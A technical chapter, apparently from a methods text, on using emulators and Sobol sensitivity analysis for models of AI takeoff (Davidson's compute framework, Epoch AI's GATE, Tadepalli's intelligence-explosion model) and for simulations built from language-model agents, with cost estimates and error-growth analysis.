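Later editions of Rhodium Group's outlook give some idea of how much the sampled uncertainty leaves out. Average projected warming in 2100 was still 2.8 °C in *Rhodium Climate Outlook 2025* and rose only to 2.9 °C in *Rhodium Climate Outlook 2026* (Mobir, Movalia and colleagues, 2026). But average projected emissions in 2050 rose by 6 billion tonnes between the 2023 and 2026 editions, to 47.4 billion. That increase is about 75 times the sampling error of the 2023 average and slightly larger than the standard deviation of the 2023 projections. It must come from new data, changes to the model or changes in accounting, which more runs in 2023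 would not have revealed.

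## Models of AI growth and takeoff

Several groups have built models of how fast AI might advance and how it would affect the economy. Like the energy models in the previous section, they link spending, technology and output, but they add a feedback loop in which better AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors. Some of these models run fast enough to sample directly, without an emulator. An emulator is most likely to help with GATE, a model from the research institute Epoch AI, because each run solves a large optimisation problem.

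### Davidson's takeoff model

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, estimated how many years would pass between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. The simplest version of the calculation is the running example, y = G/g. Davidson's best guess is that the second kind of AI takes 4 orders of magnitude more effective compute to train than the first, so G = 4. If the largest training run grows by about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year (g), the wait is y = 4/0.5 = 8 years.

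The growth rate isn't constant, however. Developers can raise it at first by devoting a larger share of the world's AI chips to one training run, but that share has a limit. Davidson estimates that they could cross a gap of 2 orders of magnitude in two to three years, compared with four years at a constant 0.5 orders of magnitude a year.

At each time step, the full model calculates the effective compute of the largest training run by multiplying the quality of AI software, the computing power a dollar buys and the dollars spent on the run. Effective compute determines the share of tasks that AI can do. The model then calculates how much people and AI systems together improve software and hardware before the next step. With Davidson's best guesses, modeling human investment more carefully lengthens the wait from 8 years to 12, and including the work done by AI then shortens it to 5.

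Epoch AI wrote the code and ran it on 10,000 random sets of inputs. For each input, half the probability lies between a conservative value and Davidson's best guess, and half between the best guess and an aggressive value. Related inputs are correlated, so a draw with fast growth in software spending usually has fast growth in hardware spending too. Epoch AI also redrew inputs that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research and development. Among runs that reached full automation by 2100, the median wait was 2.9 years, with a 10th percentile of 0.8 years and a 90th percentile of 12.5 years.

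The code's instructions don't include a run time, but 10,000 runs were evidently feasible. With that many draws, the estimated median has about a 95% chance of lying between the true 49th and 51st percentiles. That is precise enough for this purpose, so the model doesn't need an emulator.

Davidson also ranked the inputs by their effect on the wait:

1. The effective compute needed to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks.
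2. The size of the gap between 20% and 100% of tasks.
3. How much researchers duplicate one another's work when more of them work in parallel.
4. The return on software research.
5. How much easier AI research is to automate than the rest of the economy.
6. How much the tasks that AI can't yet do hold back research.
7. How far developers can make up for a smaller training run by letting the AI think for longer.

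The code for Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model* produces such a ranking by moving one input at a time from its conservative to its aggressive value while holding the others at their best guesses. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* calls this a "superficial" sensitivity analysis. Like any one-at-a-time design, it misses interactions, and the first two inputs clearly interact. A low training requirement limits the size of the gap, and developers can cross a small gap quickly by using more of the world's chips.

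A Sobol analysis of the seven inputs with a sample size of 10,000 would take 90,000 runs, nine times as many as the existing study, and would have to account for correlations between inputs. The ranking of inputs could also depend on which output is analyzed. For a fixed training requirement, a smaller gap shortens the wait between 20% and 100% automation but delays the date of full automation, because less capable systems have less time to help with research.

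The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, built the AI Futures Model to forecast when AI will automate coding and how fast AI will progress afterwards. A basic sensitivity analysis of the model found that some inputs matter much more than others. The model's web page has five main sliders for the inputs that most affect these two forecasts, and checkboxes that turn off parts of the model. Timing one run would show whether a full Sobol analysis is feasible.

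### Six inputs and two ratios

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, computed Sobol indices for a much smaller model. The paper asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating through better software alone, with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. In the model, this *software intelligence explosion* happens only if two ratios are both greater than 1:

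efficiency return = e / r

capability return = k × s × h / ((1 − σ) × r)

The first ratio compares the growth of AI efficiency, e, with the growth of research effort, r. If it is above 1, each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles the amount of AI labour that the same chips can supply. The second ratio measures whether AI takes over the remaining human tasks fast enough to stop them from holding back research. It depends on h, the growth in the length of task that AI can complete, and σ, how easily one research task can substitute for another.

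Growth rates in the table are in log points per year, so 0.69 means doubling every year. The Sobol indices are for the yes-or-no outcome.

| Input | Baseline | Range | First-order Sobol index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency growth, e | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 | 45% |
| Growth of research effort, r | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 | 11% |
| Spread of task lengths, k | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 | 2% |
| Substitution between tasks, σ | 0.61 | 0–0.83 | 2% |
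| Share of task-length growth due to software, s | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 | 1% |
| Growth of task length, h | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 | 0% |

The baselines give returns of 1.07 and 3.45. Both were above 1 in 49% of 200,000 random draws. Tadepalli cautions that this share is not the probability of an explosion.

There is no reason to emulate a model like this, because each draw takes only a few multiplications and divisions. The standard scheme for six inputs and a sample of 200,000 needs 1.6 million evaluations, which a laptop can do in about a second.

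The inputs' individual shares of the variance add up to only 61% because the inputs interact. The five inputs other than efficiency growth jointly explain 24% of the variance. Efficiency growth and its interactions must account for the rest, so its total index is 76%, compared with a first-order index of 45%.

Much of the interaction comes from scoring each draw as yes or no. The logarithm of the efficiency return is log e − log r, which has no interaction. With Tadepalli's ranges, efficiency growth accounts for about 85% of the variance in this logarithm and research effort for 15%.

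The share of draws with an explosion also depends heavily on the estimate of e. Tadepalli's primary estimate is 1.17, from the falling cost of reaching a fixed score on a science benchmark. Because that benchmark data covers a small set of open models over a short period, Tadepalli pools this estimate with three based on training, which lowers the baseline to 0.92. At 1.17, the first ratio would be above 1 in every draw, since r never exceeds 1.15. An explosion would then occur in every draw where the second ratio is above 1, raising the share from 49% to 85%.

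### What a GATE run does

Epoch AI's paper *GATE* (2025) describes a model of the world economy with three parts. The first turns investment into effective compute, the second turns effective compute into automated tasks, and the third turns human and AI labour into economic output. The economy then reinvests part of that output in AI.

Davidson's model makes assumptions about how fast spending on AI will grow, whereas in GATE an imaginary planner chooses the spending that gives people the most benefit from consumption over time. Each year the planner divides output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips, hardware research and software research, and divides computing power between training AI and running it. Each set of shares must add up to 100%, so the seven shares leave five free choices a year.

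GATE's solver plans 160 years ahead, so it has to find 800 numbers. It starts with a guess, simulates the economy, changes the numbers in the direction that increases the total benefit, and repeats until the improvement is small or it reaches a step limit. One run therefore simulates the economy many times.

The best evidence on how long a run takes comes from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the model for Epoch AI. Simulations on the website were so slow that he first thought it was broken, and one never finished. He gave no times in seconds, and the case for an emulator depends heavily on the run time. At one second each, the 120,000 runs of a ten-input Sobol analysis would take a day and a half on one processor, and direct sampling would be fine. At one minute each, they would take 83 days.

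The early results Epoch AI announced for *GATE* (2025) include computing investment above 10% of world output and economic growth at 2 to 20 times the recent rate of about 3% a year. Epoch AI advises against reading these as precise predictions. Based on its experience with the model, it considers the most important inputs to be the training requirement, the automation gap and the returns on hardware and software research. It promises a sensitivity analysis in the model's documentation to clarify which inputs matter most.

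### A proposed emulator study of GATE

The design below is a proposal and has no results. Its first step is to time GATE at perhaps 20 settings spread across the input ranges. If the runs take only a second or so, the researcher should sample GATE directly and skip the remaining steps.

The next step is to choose the inputs. GATE's documentation lists 35, and ten runs for each would make 350. A cheaper start is to vary ten inputs and keep the other 25 at their defaults:

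| Input | Default | Range | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training requirement for full automation (operations) | 10^36.5 | 10^33–10^41 | Log |
| Automation gap | 55% | 40–80% | Linear |
| Return on software research | 1.25 | 0.5–3 | Log |
| Return on hardware research | 5.2 | 4.3–7.1 | Log |
| Maximum software efficiency (2025 = 1) | 10^4 | 50–10^8 | Log |
| Initial doubling time of software efficiency | 16 months | 8–24 months | Log |
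| Adjustment-cost exponent for chips | 4 | 3–5 | Linear |
| Adjustment timescale for chips | 2 years | 1–4 years | Log |
| Substitution between tasks | 0.61 | 0.17–0.83 | Linear |
| Discount rate | 5% | 3–7% | Linear |

The automation gap measures, in orders of magnitude, the part of the distance from today's largest training run to full automation over which AI takes over new tasks. The adjustment-cost exponent sets how steeply costs rise when the world tries to add chips quickly.

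The logarithmic scale matters most for the training requirement. If a hundred-run design divided the range from 10^33 to 10^41 into equal slices on a linear scale, only one run would fall below about 10^39, and it would represent six of the eight orders of magnitude, including the default.

Some inputs need to be combined or transformed before sampling. GATE's return on hardware research is the ratio of two exponents, and the paper gives a range for each. Sampling them separately would allow returns from 0.06 to 100, but the evidence the paper cites supports about 4.3 to 7.1. The paper measures substitution with a parameter ρ that ranges from −5 to −0.2. Sampling ρ evenly would put three-quarters of the runs below a substitution elasticity of 0.42, well under the default of 0.61, so the table uses the elasticity, 1/(1 − ρ).

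Some input ranges also differ between sources. The *GATE* paper puts maximum software efficiency between 50 and 10^8, but the online documentation's explanation of this input gives 100 to 10^12. The researcher should choose one range before starting and report the choice.

The main design is a Latin hypercube of 100 settings, following the rule of ten runs per input, with a separate set of 50 settings for testing. At one minute per run, the 150 runs take two and a half hours.

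Four outputs would be useful to emulate: whether full automation happens within the model's usual 80-year planning period, the year it happens, the time from 20% to 100% of tasks automated, and the highest share of world output that goes to AI. The first needs an emulator that predicts a probability. Emulators for the others need only the runs in which full automation happens in that period. Outputs from after full automation aren't worth emulating, because Epoch AI expects the model to predict them poorly.

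GATE works in one-year steps, so reading off the first year of full automation adds a rounding error with a standard deviation of about 0.3 years. Interpolating the logarithm of training compute between the last year below the requirement and the first year above it can reduce this error.

A Gaussian process with a Matérn kernel, a linear trend and a noise term is a sensible first emulator. The trend should include the width G of the automation gap in orders of magnitude, since the time to cross the gap should be roughly proportional to G/g. At GATE's defaults, the largest training run in 2025 used 5 × 10^25 operations, so full automation is 10.8 orders of magnitude away and the gap is 55% of that distance, or 5.9. Across the ranges in the table, the gap varies from 2.9 to 12.2.

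The 50 test settings then give the emulator's error and coverage. An error of one year may be fine for a Sobol analysis if automation dates differ by decades, but too large for comparing two policies that change the date by six months. Comparing policies also requires paired test runs, here with different adjustment-cost exponents.

If the emulator passes, it can make the 120,000 predictions in the Sobol analysis. The training requirement will probably dominate because its range is so wide. Repeating the analysis with that input fixed at a few values would show which other inputs matter to someone who already has a view about the training requirement. With an emulator, these repeats take very little extra computation, which is an advantage even if enough processors could finish the original 120,000 runs in a day.

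Finally, the researcher should check whether it was reasonable to fix 25 inputs. This takes another 20 runs that vary those inputs and keep the main ten at their defaults. If the outputs vary across these runs by much more than the emulator's typical error, at least one of the fixed inputs matters, and the study needs a larger design.

### When the optimiser fails

Epoch AI warns that GATE's predictions become unreliable for some input values because the solver doesn't find the best plan. This can happen when substitution between tasks is very weak, when the substitution parameter ρ is very close to zero, or when risk aversion is very high or very close to one. A very small automation gap is also a problem because it makes automation happen in jumps.

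GATE has two built-in checks. One solves a simpler version of the problem with far fewer choices. If the resulting plan gives people more benefit than the full solver's plan, the full solver has failed. The other check changes how the model values very high consumption, to detect numerical problems there. Epoch AI also suggests changing the inputs slightly to see whether an odd result persists.

An emulator study could apply these checks to every run and also start the solver from several different guesses. The researcher could then keep the plan with the highest total benefit, which the planner aims to maximise. This would help because the solver could get stuck at a plan that beats its close neighbours but isn't the best overall. The paper doesn't explain how the solver avoids this, and its appendix still contains an editor's note asking for that explanation. Even with several starting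 guesses, the plan kept may not be the best one.

To measure the error that remains, the researcher could rerun 20 settings with every input moved by a tiny amount. If the automation date typically moves by half a year, the emulator's noise term should have a standard deviation of about that size.

A large jump between two nearly identical settings could be a solver error or a real threshold. Rerunning both settings with more starting guesses and a stricter stopping rule should help distinguish these causes, because the jump will usually shrink if it comes from solver error and remain if it comes from a threshold. An economist who reviewed the model for Epoch AI found the curves on the website "too jagged" and suggested smoothing them for display. An emulator should use the unsmoothed values, since smoothing would hide evidence of solver error.

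The researcher should record settings at which the simulation never finishes, as with any crashed run, and could fit a separate emulator to the probability of failure. If failures cluster where tasks are poor substitutes, for example, the completed runs will include too few of the scenarios in which human bottlenecks slow growth the most.

### Input ranges that newer data have overtaken

An emulator is only as current as the ranges it covers, and AI data change quickly. Tadepalli's 2026 estimates already differ from some older assumptions:

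| Input | Davidson, 2023 | GATE, 2025 | Tadepalli, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of software efficiency | 30 months | 16 months (8–24) | 9 months (4–20) |
| Yearly growth of human research effort | 20–25% | Chosen by the planner | 140% (90–220%) |

These figures measure somewhat different things. Davidson and Epoch AI both deliberately assumed that progress towards AI that can do everything would be slower than progress on particular benchmarks. Tadepalli's figure for research effort comes from staff numbers at leading AI companies, which have probably grown faster than the field as a whole. Even so, a new GATE study should extend the fast end of the software range from eight months to about four months.

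GATE's starting values also need updating. Its figure for the largest training run comes from Gemini Ultra, which Google announced in 2023. Each tenfold increase in the largest run since then shortens the remaining distance to full automation by one order of magnitude.

Events have also ruled out some runs. Davidson repeated the 10,000-run study with a lower training requirement, and in about a tenth of those runs AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks by the start of 2027, which it can't do as of December 2026. In the main study, only about one run in a hundred reached that point before late 2025. Anyone reusing these samples should drop the runs that events have contradicted, as history matching does. This would move the remaining forecasts slightly later.

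### Changes in structure

Updating the parameter ranges doesn't help if the model's equations are wrong. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its earlier forecasting model, and its median date for automated coding moved three to five years later. Most of that shift came from changes to the model's structure. Neither an emulator nor a Sobol analysis of the old model could have revealed the effect of those changes.

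Tadepalli's paper makes it possible to measure the effect of one structural choice. Earlier models of this kind treat AI research as a single quantity, so enough copies of a weak researcher can replace a strong one. In such a model, an explosion requires only the efficiency condition, which holds in 56% of the draws. Adding the capability condition lowers the share to 49%. Tadepalli's model also leaves out the chips needed for training and experiments. A shortage of them could prevent an explosion, and the paper doesn't estimate how much including them would change the result.

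GATE's structural assumptions have larger effects. With default inputs, the planner immediately puts 20% of world output into AI, nearly $20 trillion a year. Epoch AI, which developed GATE, estimates that actual spending on computing in 2024 was about $200 billion. Calibrating GATE to current spending would probably either reject almost every setting or require a very large allowance for model discrepancy, because a planner with perfect foresight behaves so differently from real investors. An optional feature makes investors uncertain about how much AI can automate, so they invest less aggressively.

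The reviewers identified other assumptions that no input range covers. The economist warned that many of GATE's qualitative predictions might be fragile because the model keeps the relationship between human and AI labour fixed, whereas AI may change from assisting experienced workers to replacing them. Greenblatt argued that the model in effect ignores AI that is much faster or better than humans. Even the scenario GATE labels the 95th percentile was much less aggressive than Greenblatt's median forecast.

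If a model has switches between structural assumptions, as GATE and the AI Futures Model do, a researcher can include them in the experimental design as categorical variables and report how much each one changes the output. Running two or more models with the same values for shared inputs, such as the training requirement and the return on software research, would show how much their outputs still differ. Both methods cover only structures that someone has already programmed.

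After the 10,000 runs, Davidson used judgement to widen the distribution, allowing for sudden jumps in ability and for delays that the model omits. The median stayed at about three years, but the 10th percentile fell from 0.8 years to 0.3 and the 90th rose from 12.5 to 20.

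## Simulated populations of language-model agents

In some simulations, a language model generates the actions of each simulated person, company or AI system. The software describes an agent's situation in a prompt, the model outputs an action, and the software updates the simulated world. Each agent needs at least one model call per step, so simulating 17 agents for 100 steps takes at least 1,700 calls.

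### What a run costs

Short prompts to a small language model are cheap. *E2SIM* (2026), a simulation of everyday behaviour, lists GPT-5.6 Luna at $0.20 per million input tokens (pieces of words) and $1.20 per million output tokens. At those prices, 1,700 calls with 600 input and 20 output tokens each would cost about 25 cents. Stronger models cost more. In *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), 43,074 calls to Claude Opus 4.8 cost $138.76, so 1,700 similar calls would cost about $5.50.

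Larger simulations are expensive. In *SimCity*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2025) simulated a city whose households, firms, government and central bank all act through language models. A standard run of 180 monthly steps cost around $180, and they checked their results with three random seeds. At that price, a modest emulator design of 100 settings with ten seeds each would cost about $180,000. The simulation of moral evolution in *Why Are We Moral?* (2025) costs about $38 a run at GPT-5-mini prices, and later steps cost more than early ones, partly because the prompts get longer.

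Runs can also take a long time. A workflow in *AgentEconomist* (2026) with five households and five iterations takes 20 minutes and 500,000 tokens. Both grow roughly in proportion to the number of households, so 1,000 households would take about 67 hours. In *APS*, Zheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) simulated eight rounds of public reaction to a hypothetical subway attack. A full run with 100,000 people took 800,000 model calls, 15 hours and $60, and one with ten million people took 80 million calls and nine and a half days.

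### Emulating the outcome or the agent

A researcher can emulate the outcome of the whole simulation, as in most of the earlier examples, but each run then provides only one training example. Alternatively, the researcher can emulate a single agent's response to its situation and use the emulator to make the agents' choices in the simulation. Each call to the language model then provides a training example, so the 1,700 calls in one run provide 1,700 examples. Barde's emulator of a simulated economy similarly gained many examples per run by predicting one quarter at a time.

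An agent emulator can also be reused when settings that aren't in the prompt change. If the prompt leaves out population size, for example, the emulator can run with ten times as many agents without any new language-model calls. However, its mistakes change its later inputs. An outcome emulator avoids this problem because its training runs already include the effects of agents reacting to one another.

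### Agents on a circle

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, studied a very simple population. Each of 17 agents has a position on a circle, which changes at every step:

new position = old position + ω + K × action

The action is −1 (move back), 0 (stay) or +1 (advance). Each agent has its own drift ω, between −0.05 and 0.05 radians a step, and the coupling K sets how far an action moves the agent. Without actions, the fastest and slowest agents would drift 10 radians (about 1.6 full circles) apart over 100 steps, so a population can stay together only through its agents' actions.

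Each agent reads where the others are relative to itself. The prompt leaves out K, ω and all earlier actions, and it contains no instruction to line up with the others. Ezaki and colleagues described the same positions in three ways:

- *Moments* gives six numbers, the averages of cos(mδ) and sin(mδ) for m = 1, 2 and 3, where δ is another agent's relative position. They show roughly whether the others form one group, two opposite groups or three.
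- *Centers* divides the circle into 24 equal slices and gives the share of agents in each, labelled by the middle of the slice.
- *Intervals* gives the same 24 shares, labelled by the edges of the slice.

They ran each description from the same six random starting arrangements. A population counted as aligned if its final score was at least 0.9, on a scale where 1 means that all agents are at the same point and 0 that they are evenly spread. The table shows how many of the six runs ended aligned:

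| Description | GPT-5.4-mini, K = 0.08 | GPT-5.4-mini, K = 0.15 | Claude Haiku 4.5, K = 0.08 | Claude Haiku 4.5, K = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moments | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Centers | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Intervals | 0 | 0 | 5 | 6 |

With the moments description, GPT agents align and Claude agents don't, so the conclusion from testing only one of these models would depend on which one was tested.

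The populations reached different states, so Ezaki and colleagues isolated the effect of wording by taking 48 states from the GPT runs and showing each one to GPT in all three forms. They compared the action probabilities by their *total variation distance*, which is 0 for identical probabilities and 1 for no overlap. The average distance between descriptions was 0.34, compared with 0.09 between two batches of calls with the same description. The centers and intervals descriptions differed by 0.29, although they contain the same 24 shares. Adding irrelevant text to the moments description, without changing its numbers, shifted responses by 0.41. They didn't test this addition in a live population, so its effect on alignment is unknown.

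### Three emulators of GPT

Ezaki and colleagues fitted a separate emulator to GPT's responses under each description. Each emulator takes numerical features of the other agents' positions, such as the moments, and returns the probabilities of the three actions. The training data came mostly from artificial arrangements, such as a single cluster of agents rotated around the circle.

All three emulators met the accuracy criteria the team had set in advance for predictions on held-out controlled inputs. The centers and intervals emulators also beat a baseline that used only the number of other agents. All three would have passed the kind of test described earlier for ordinary emulators.

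The team next tested whether the training data covered the states that interacting populations reach. For each such state, they found the 16 most similar training inputs and checked how close those inputs were to it and whether GPT had responded to them consistently.

| Description | Held-out controlled inputs | Coverage of population states | New live runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centers | Passed | Failed, with none of 36 states covered | Not attempted |
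| Intervals | Passed | Failed, with 5% of 1,430 states covered | Not attempted |
| Moments | Passed | Passed, but with wrong predictions at some states | 44 runs, after a revision |

For centers, GPT mostly stayed put in the population states but had moved in the most similar training inputs. The failure for intervals is more surprising because every state had an exact match in the training data. Yet in 64% of the states, GPT's responses to similar inputs disagreed too much to support a prediction. The features may omit something that affects GPT's choices, or the responses may have been noisy or changed over time. A warning based only on distance from the training data would not have detected this failure, because the distance was zero.

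The moments emulator had adequate coverage but failed on states from live runs. In 30 of these states GPT always moved, but the emulator gave it an average 13% chance of staying. GPT tends to stay when the other agents form two opposite groups of exactly equal size, and to move when one group is even 2% larger. The emulator averages responses to similar inputs, so it probably blurred this threshold.

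Ezaki and colleagues repaired the moments emulator by splitting its inputs, much as a treed Gaussian process does to handle a jump. A rule sends balanced states to one predictor and all others to a second. With this change, the chance of staying in those 30 states fell to 3%. They then froze the revised emulator and compared it with 44 new GPT runs, which used new values of K and populations of 9 or 17 agents and took 55,600 calls.

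The revision reduced the average error in the share of agents moving by 0.057 and in the final alignment score by 0.013, which is a small gain on a scale from 0 to 1. Some predictions got worse. The test shows that the revised emulator is better on average than the original, but does not show that it can replace GPT.

### How small errors grow

An agent emulator can be nearly right at every step and still give the wrong outcome. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, examines a rule that De Marzo, Castellano and García fitted to language models choosing between two opinions. If the majority opinion leads by a margin m, an agent adopts it with probability

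½ [1 + tanh(βm)]

where β measures how strongly agents follow the majority. Suppose that the language model's true β is 1.1 and an emulator estimates it as 0.95. With a 55–45 split, m is 0.1, and the chance of adopting the majority opinion is 55.5% for the language model and 54.7% for the emulator. A test on single responses would need tens of thousands of calls to detect a gap that small. But if everyone chooses again in each round, a large population of language-model agents moves to a 75–25 split within about 40 rounds, while the emulated population drifts back towards 50–50. A majority sustains itself only if β is above 1.

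Itkin also gives a general limit on this growth. If each step adds an error of at most ε and multiplies the existing error by at most L, the total after T steps is at most

ε (Lᵀ − 1) / (L − 1)

With ε = 0.01 and 100 steps, the limit is 0.1 if L is 0.9, 1 if L is 1, and 26 if L is 1.05. A limit of 26 is no use for a quantity between 0 and 1.

The formula assumes that ε is the same in every state the run reaches, which is optimistic. Small errors can move the population into states that were never sampled, where the emulator's next error may be much larger. In the circle simulation, an emulator that stays too often could keep a population scattered for longer than GPT would, and its training data may contain few such states.

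One remedy is to run the simulation with the emulator, send a sample of the states it reaches to the language model, add the responses to the training data and refit. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a version of this loop for imitation learning in 2011. Querying 200 states 16 times each takes 3,200 calls, fewer than two runs of the circle simulation use.

### Accurate agents, inaccurate populations

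Guan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents*, trained emulators on a language model's responses and used one to simulate how opinions spread through a network. One topic was whether humans will build a city on Mars within 50 years. The version with the best accuracy score on individual responses (0.843) was off by 7.1 percentage points in estimating the share of interactions that change someone's opinion, while a version with a slightly lower score (0.835) was off by only 2.5 points.

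The best guess about each agent may describe the group poorly. If every agent has a 30% chance of changing its mind, always guessing "no change" is right 70% of the time, but in a simulation built on those guesses, no agent would ever change its mind. An agent emulator should therefore predict the probability of each action and draw actions at random using those probabilities.

Five runs of a billion agents each, with different seeds, varied by less than 0.01%. They agreed this closely because the population was so large, and their agreement isn't evidence of accuracy because all five used the same emulator. On another topic, whether AI will cause mass unemployment, the best of five emulator types was off by 8.6 points on the share of opinions that changed. In a network of 10,000 agents, Guan and colleagues varied the share of language-model calls replaced by the emulator from none to all,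 and the opinion curves kept a similar shape.

Zheng and colleagues compared an emulator of this type with full language-model runs. They measured the difference between the final distributions of choices with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The emulator's divergence was 0.166 with 10,000 agents and 0.264 with ten million, although part of that increase may come from a switch to a different language model for the larger runs. The emulator's only inputs were an agent's profile and the round number, so it couldn't account for neighbours or the agent's own earlier choice. A random forest that also received the previous choice, and that the team refitted every round, had a divergence of 0.017 with 10,000 agents but used about twice as many language-model calls.

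Their own method still calls the language model in every round, but only for selected agents, and interpolates the choices of the rest. It also checks a random sample of the interpolated choices against the language model. Suppose interpolation puts 60% of the population in favour of leaving the city. In the sample, interpolation gives 61% but the language model gives 52%, so the method lowers the estimate for the whole population by nine points, to 51%. For the same total number of calls, this correction cut the divergence from 0.075 to 0.019. It corrects the reported total but not the individual choices that feed into the next round.

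Itkin used much simpler emulators, with two to 12 parameters. One imitates the households in EconAgent, a simulated economy in which language models decide each month whether to work and how much to spend. Itkin fitted it to 6,000 DeepSeek decisions that cost $0.67. EconAgent's published correlation between unemployment and inflation is −0.62, and Itkin's closest version gave −0.67. But the published figure came from GPT agents, and emulators of other DeepSeek models gave −0.78 and −0.84, so the near match is weak evidence that the emulator is accurate.

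EconAgent also reproduces the usual link between unemployment and output, with a correlation of −0.92. Itkin found that the correlation is −0.998 when households choose at random whether to work, because the simulation calculates output almost directly from the number of workers. Reproducing this link therefore does not show that an emulator has captured how households behave.

Itkin argues that the accuracy of such simple emulators depends on what each agent sees. If all agents respond to the same number, such as national inflation, individual errors average out and quadrupling the population halves the error. If agents respond to their own communities, the error stops shrinking. The error can also stop shrinking if the response is curved, because the average response to varied signals then differs from the response to the average signal. When agents decided whether to work, the error stayed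 at 0.018 as the population grew from 100 to 3,200. Itkin had predicted that it would keep falling, and identified the curvature afterwards.

### Wording, versions and seeds

These results affect which runs a researcher should choose, because prompt wording and model version are categorical inputs, like the policy switches discussed earlier, and an emulator can't interpolate between them. In Itkin's tests, describing inflation in stronger language changed the emulated correlation from −0.43 to +0.04. When DeepSeek reasoned before answering, the wording made little difference (−0.73 and −0.66). Guan and colleagues found that conversations about short videos changed opinions 30% of the time in Chinese and 25% in French.

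A sliced Latin hypercube could give each combination of model and wording its own small design. With two models, three wordings, ten settings per combination and 20 seeds per setting, this would take 1,200 runs, or about two million calls. For the circle simulation, that would cost roughly $300 at GPT-5.6 Luna prices and $6,600 at the Opus 4.8 cost per call.

Ezaki and colleagues used six seeds per condition because of the cost. With six pairs, a two-sided sign test can't give a p-value below 0.031, even if all six differences go in the same direction. Six aligned runs out of six are also compatible with a true rate as low as about 61%, and 20 out of 20 would raise that lower limit to 86%. Ezaki and colleagues could use seeds to fix the starting positions, but not the language model's own randomness, because Anthropic's interface accepts no seed for it. Saving every response still lets others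 repeat the analysis without new calls.

A provider can also change a language model without changing its name, which could make an emulator outdated. Ezaki and colleagues ran their populations in July 2026 and some follow-up tests on Claude in September, and they caution that the model may have changed in between even though its name stayed the same. Zheng and colleagues note that a new model or prompt format generally requires collecting new responses and refitting the emulator.

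Researchers can check whether a model has changed by saving a fixed set of states and querying the model on them again before each new use of the emulator. Repeating the 48 states 16 times each takes 768 calls, less than half a run. For GPT, the distance between repeated batches was 0.09, which is roughly the difference to expect from chance, so a much larger distance would be a reason to refit. Researchers who use an open-weight model can avoid unannounced changes by storing its files.
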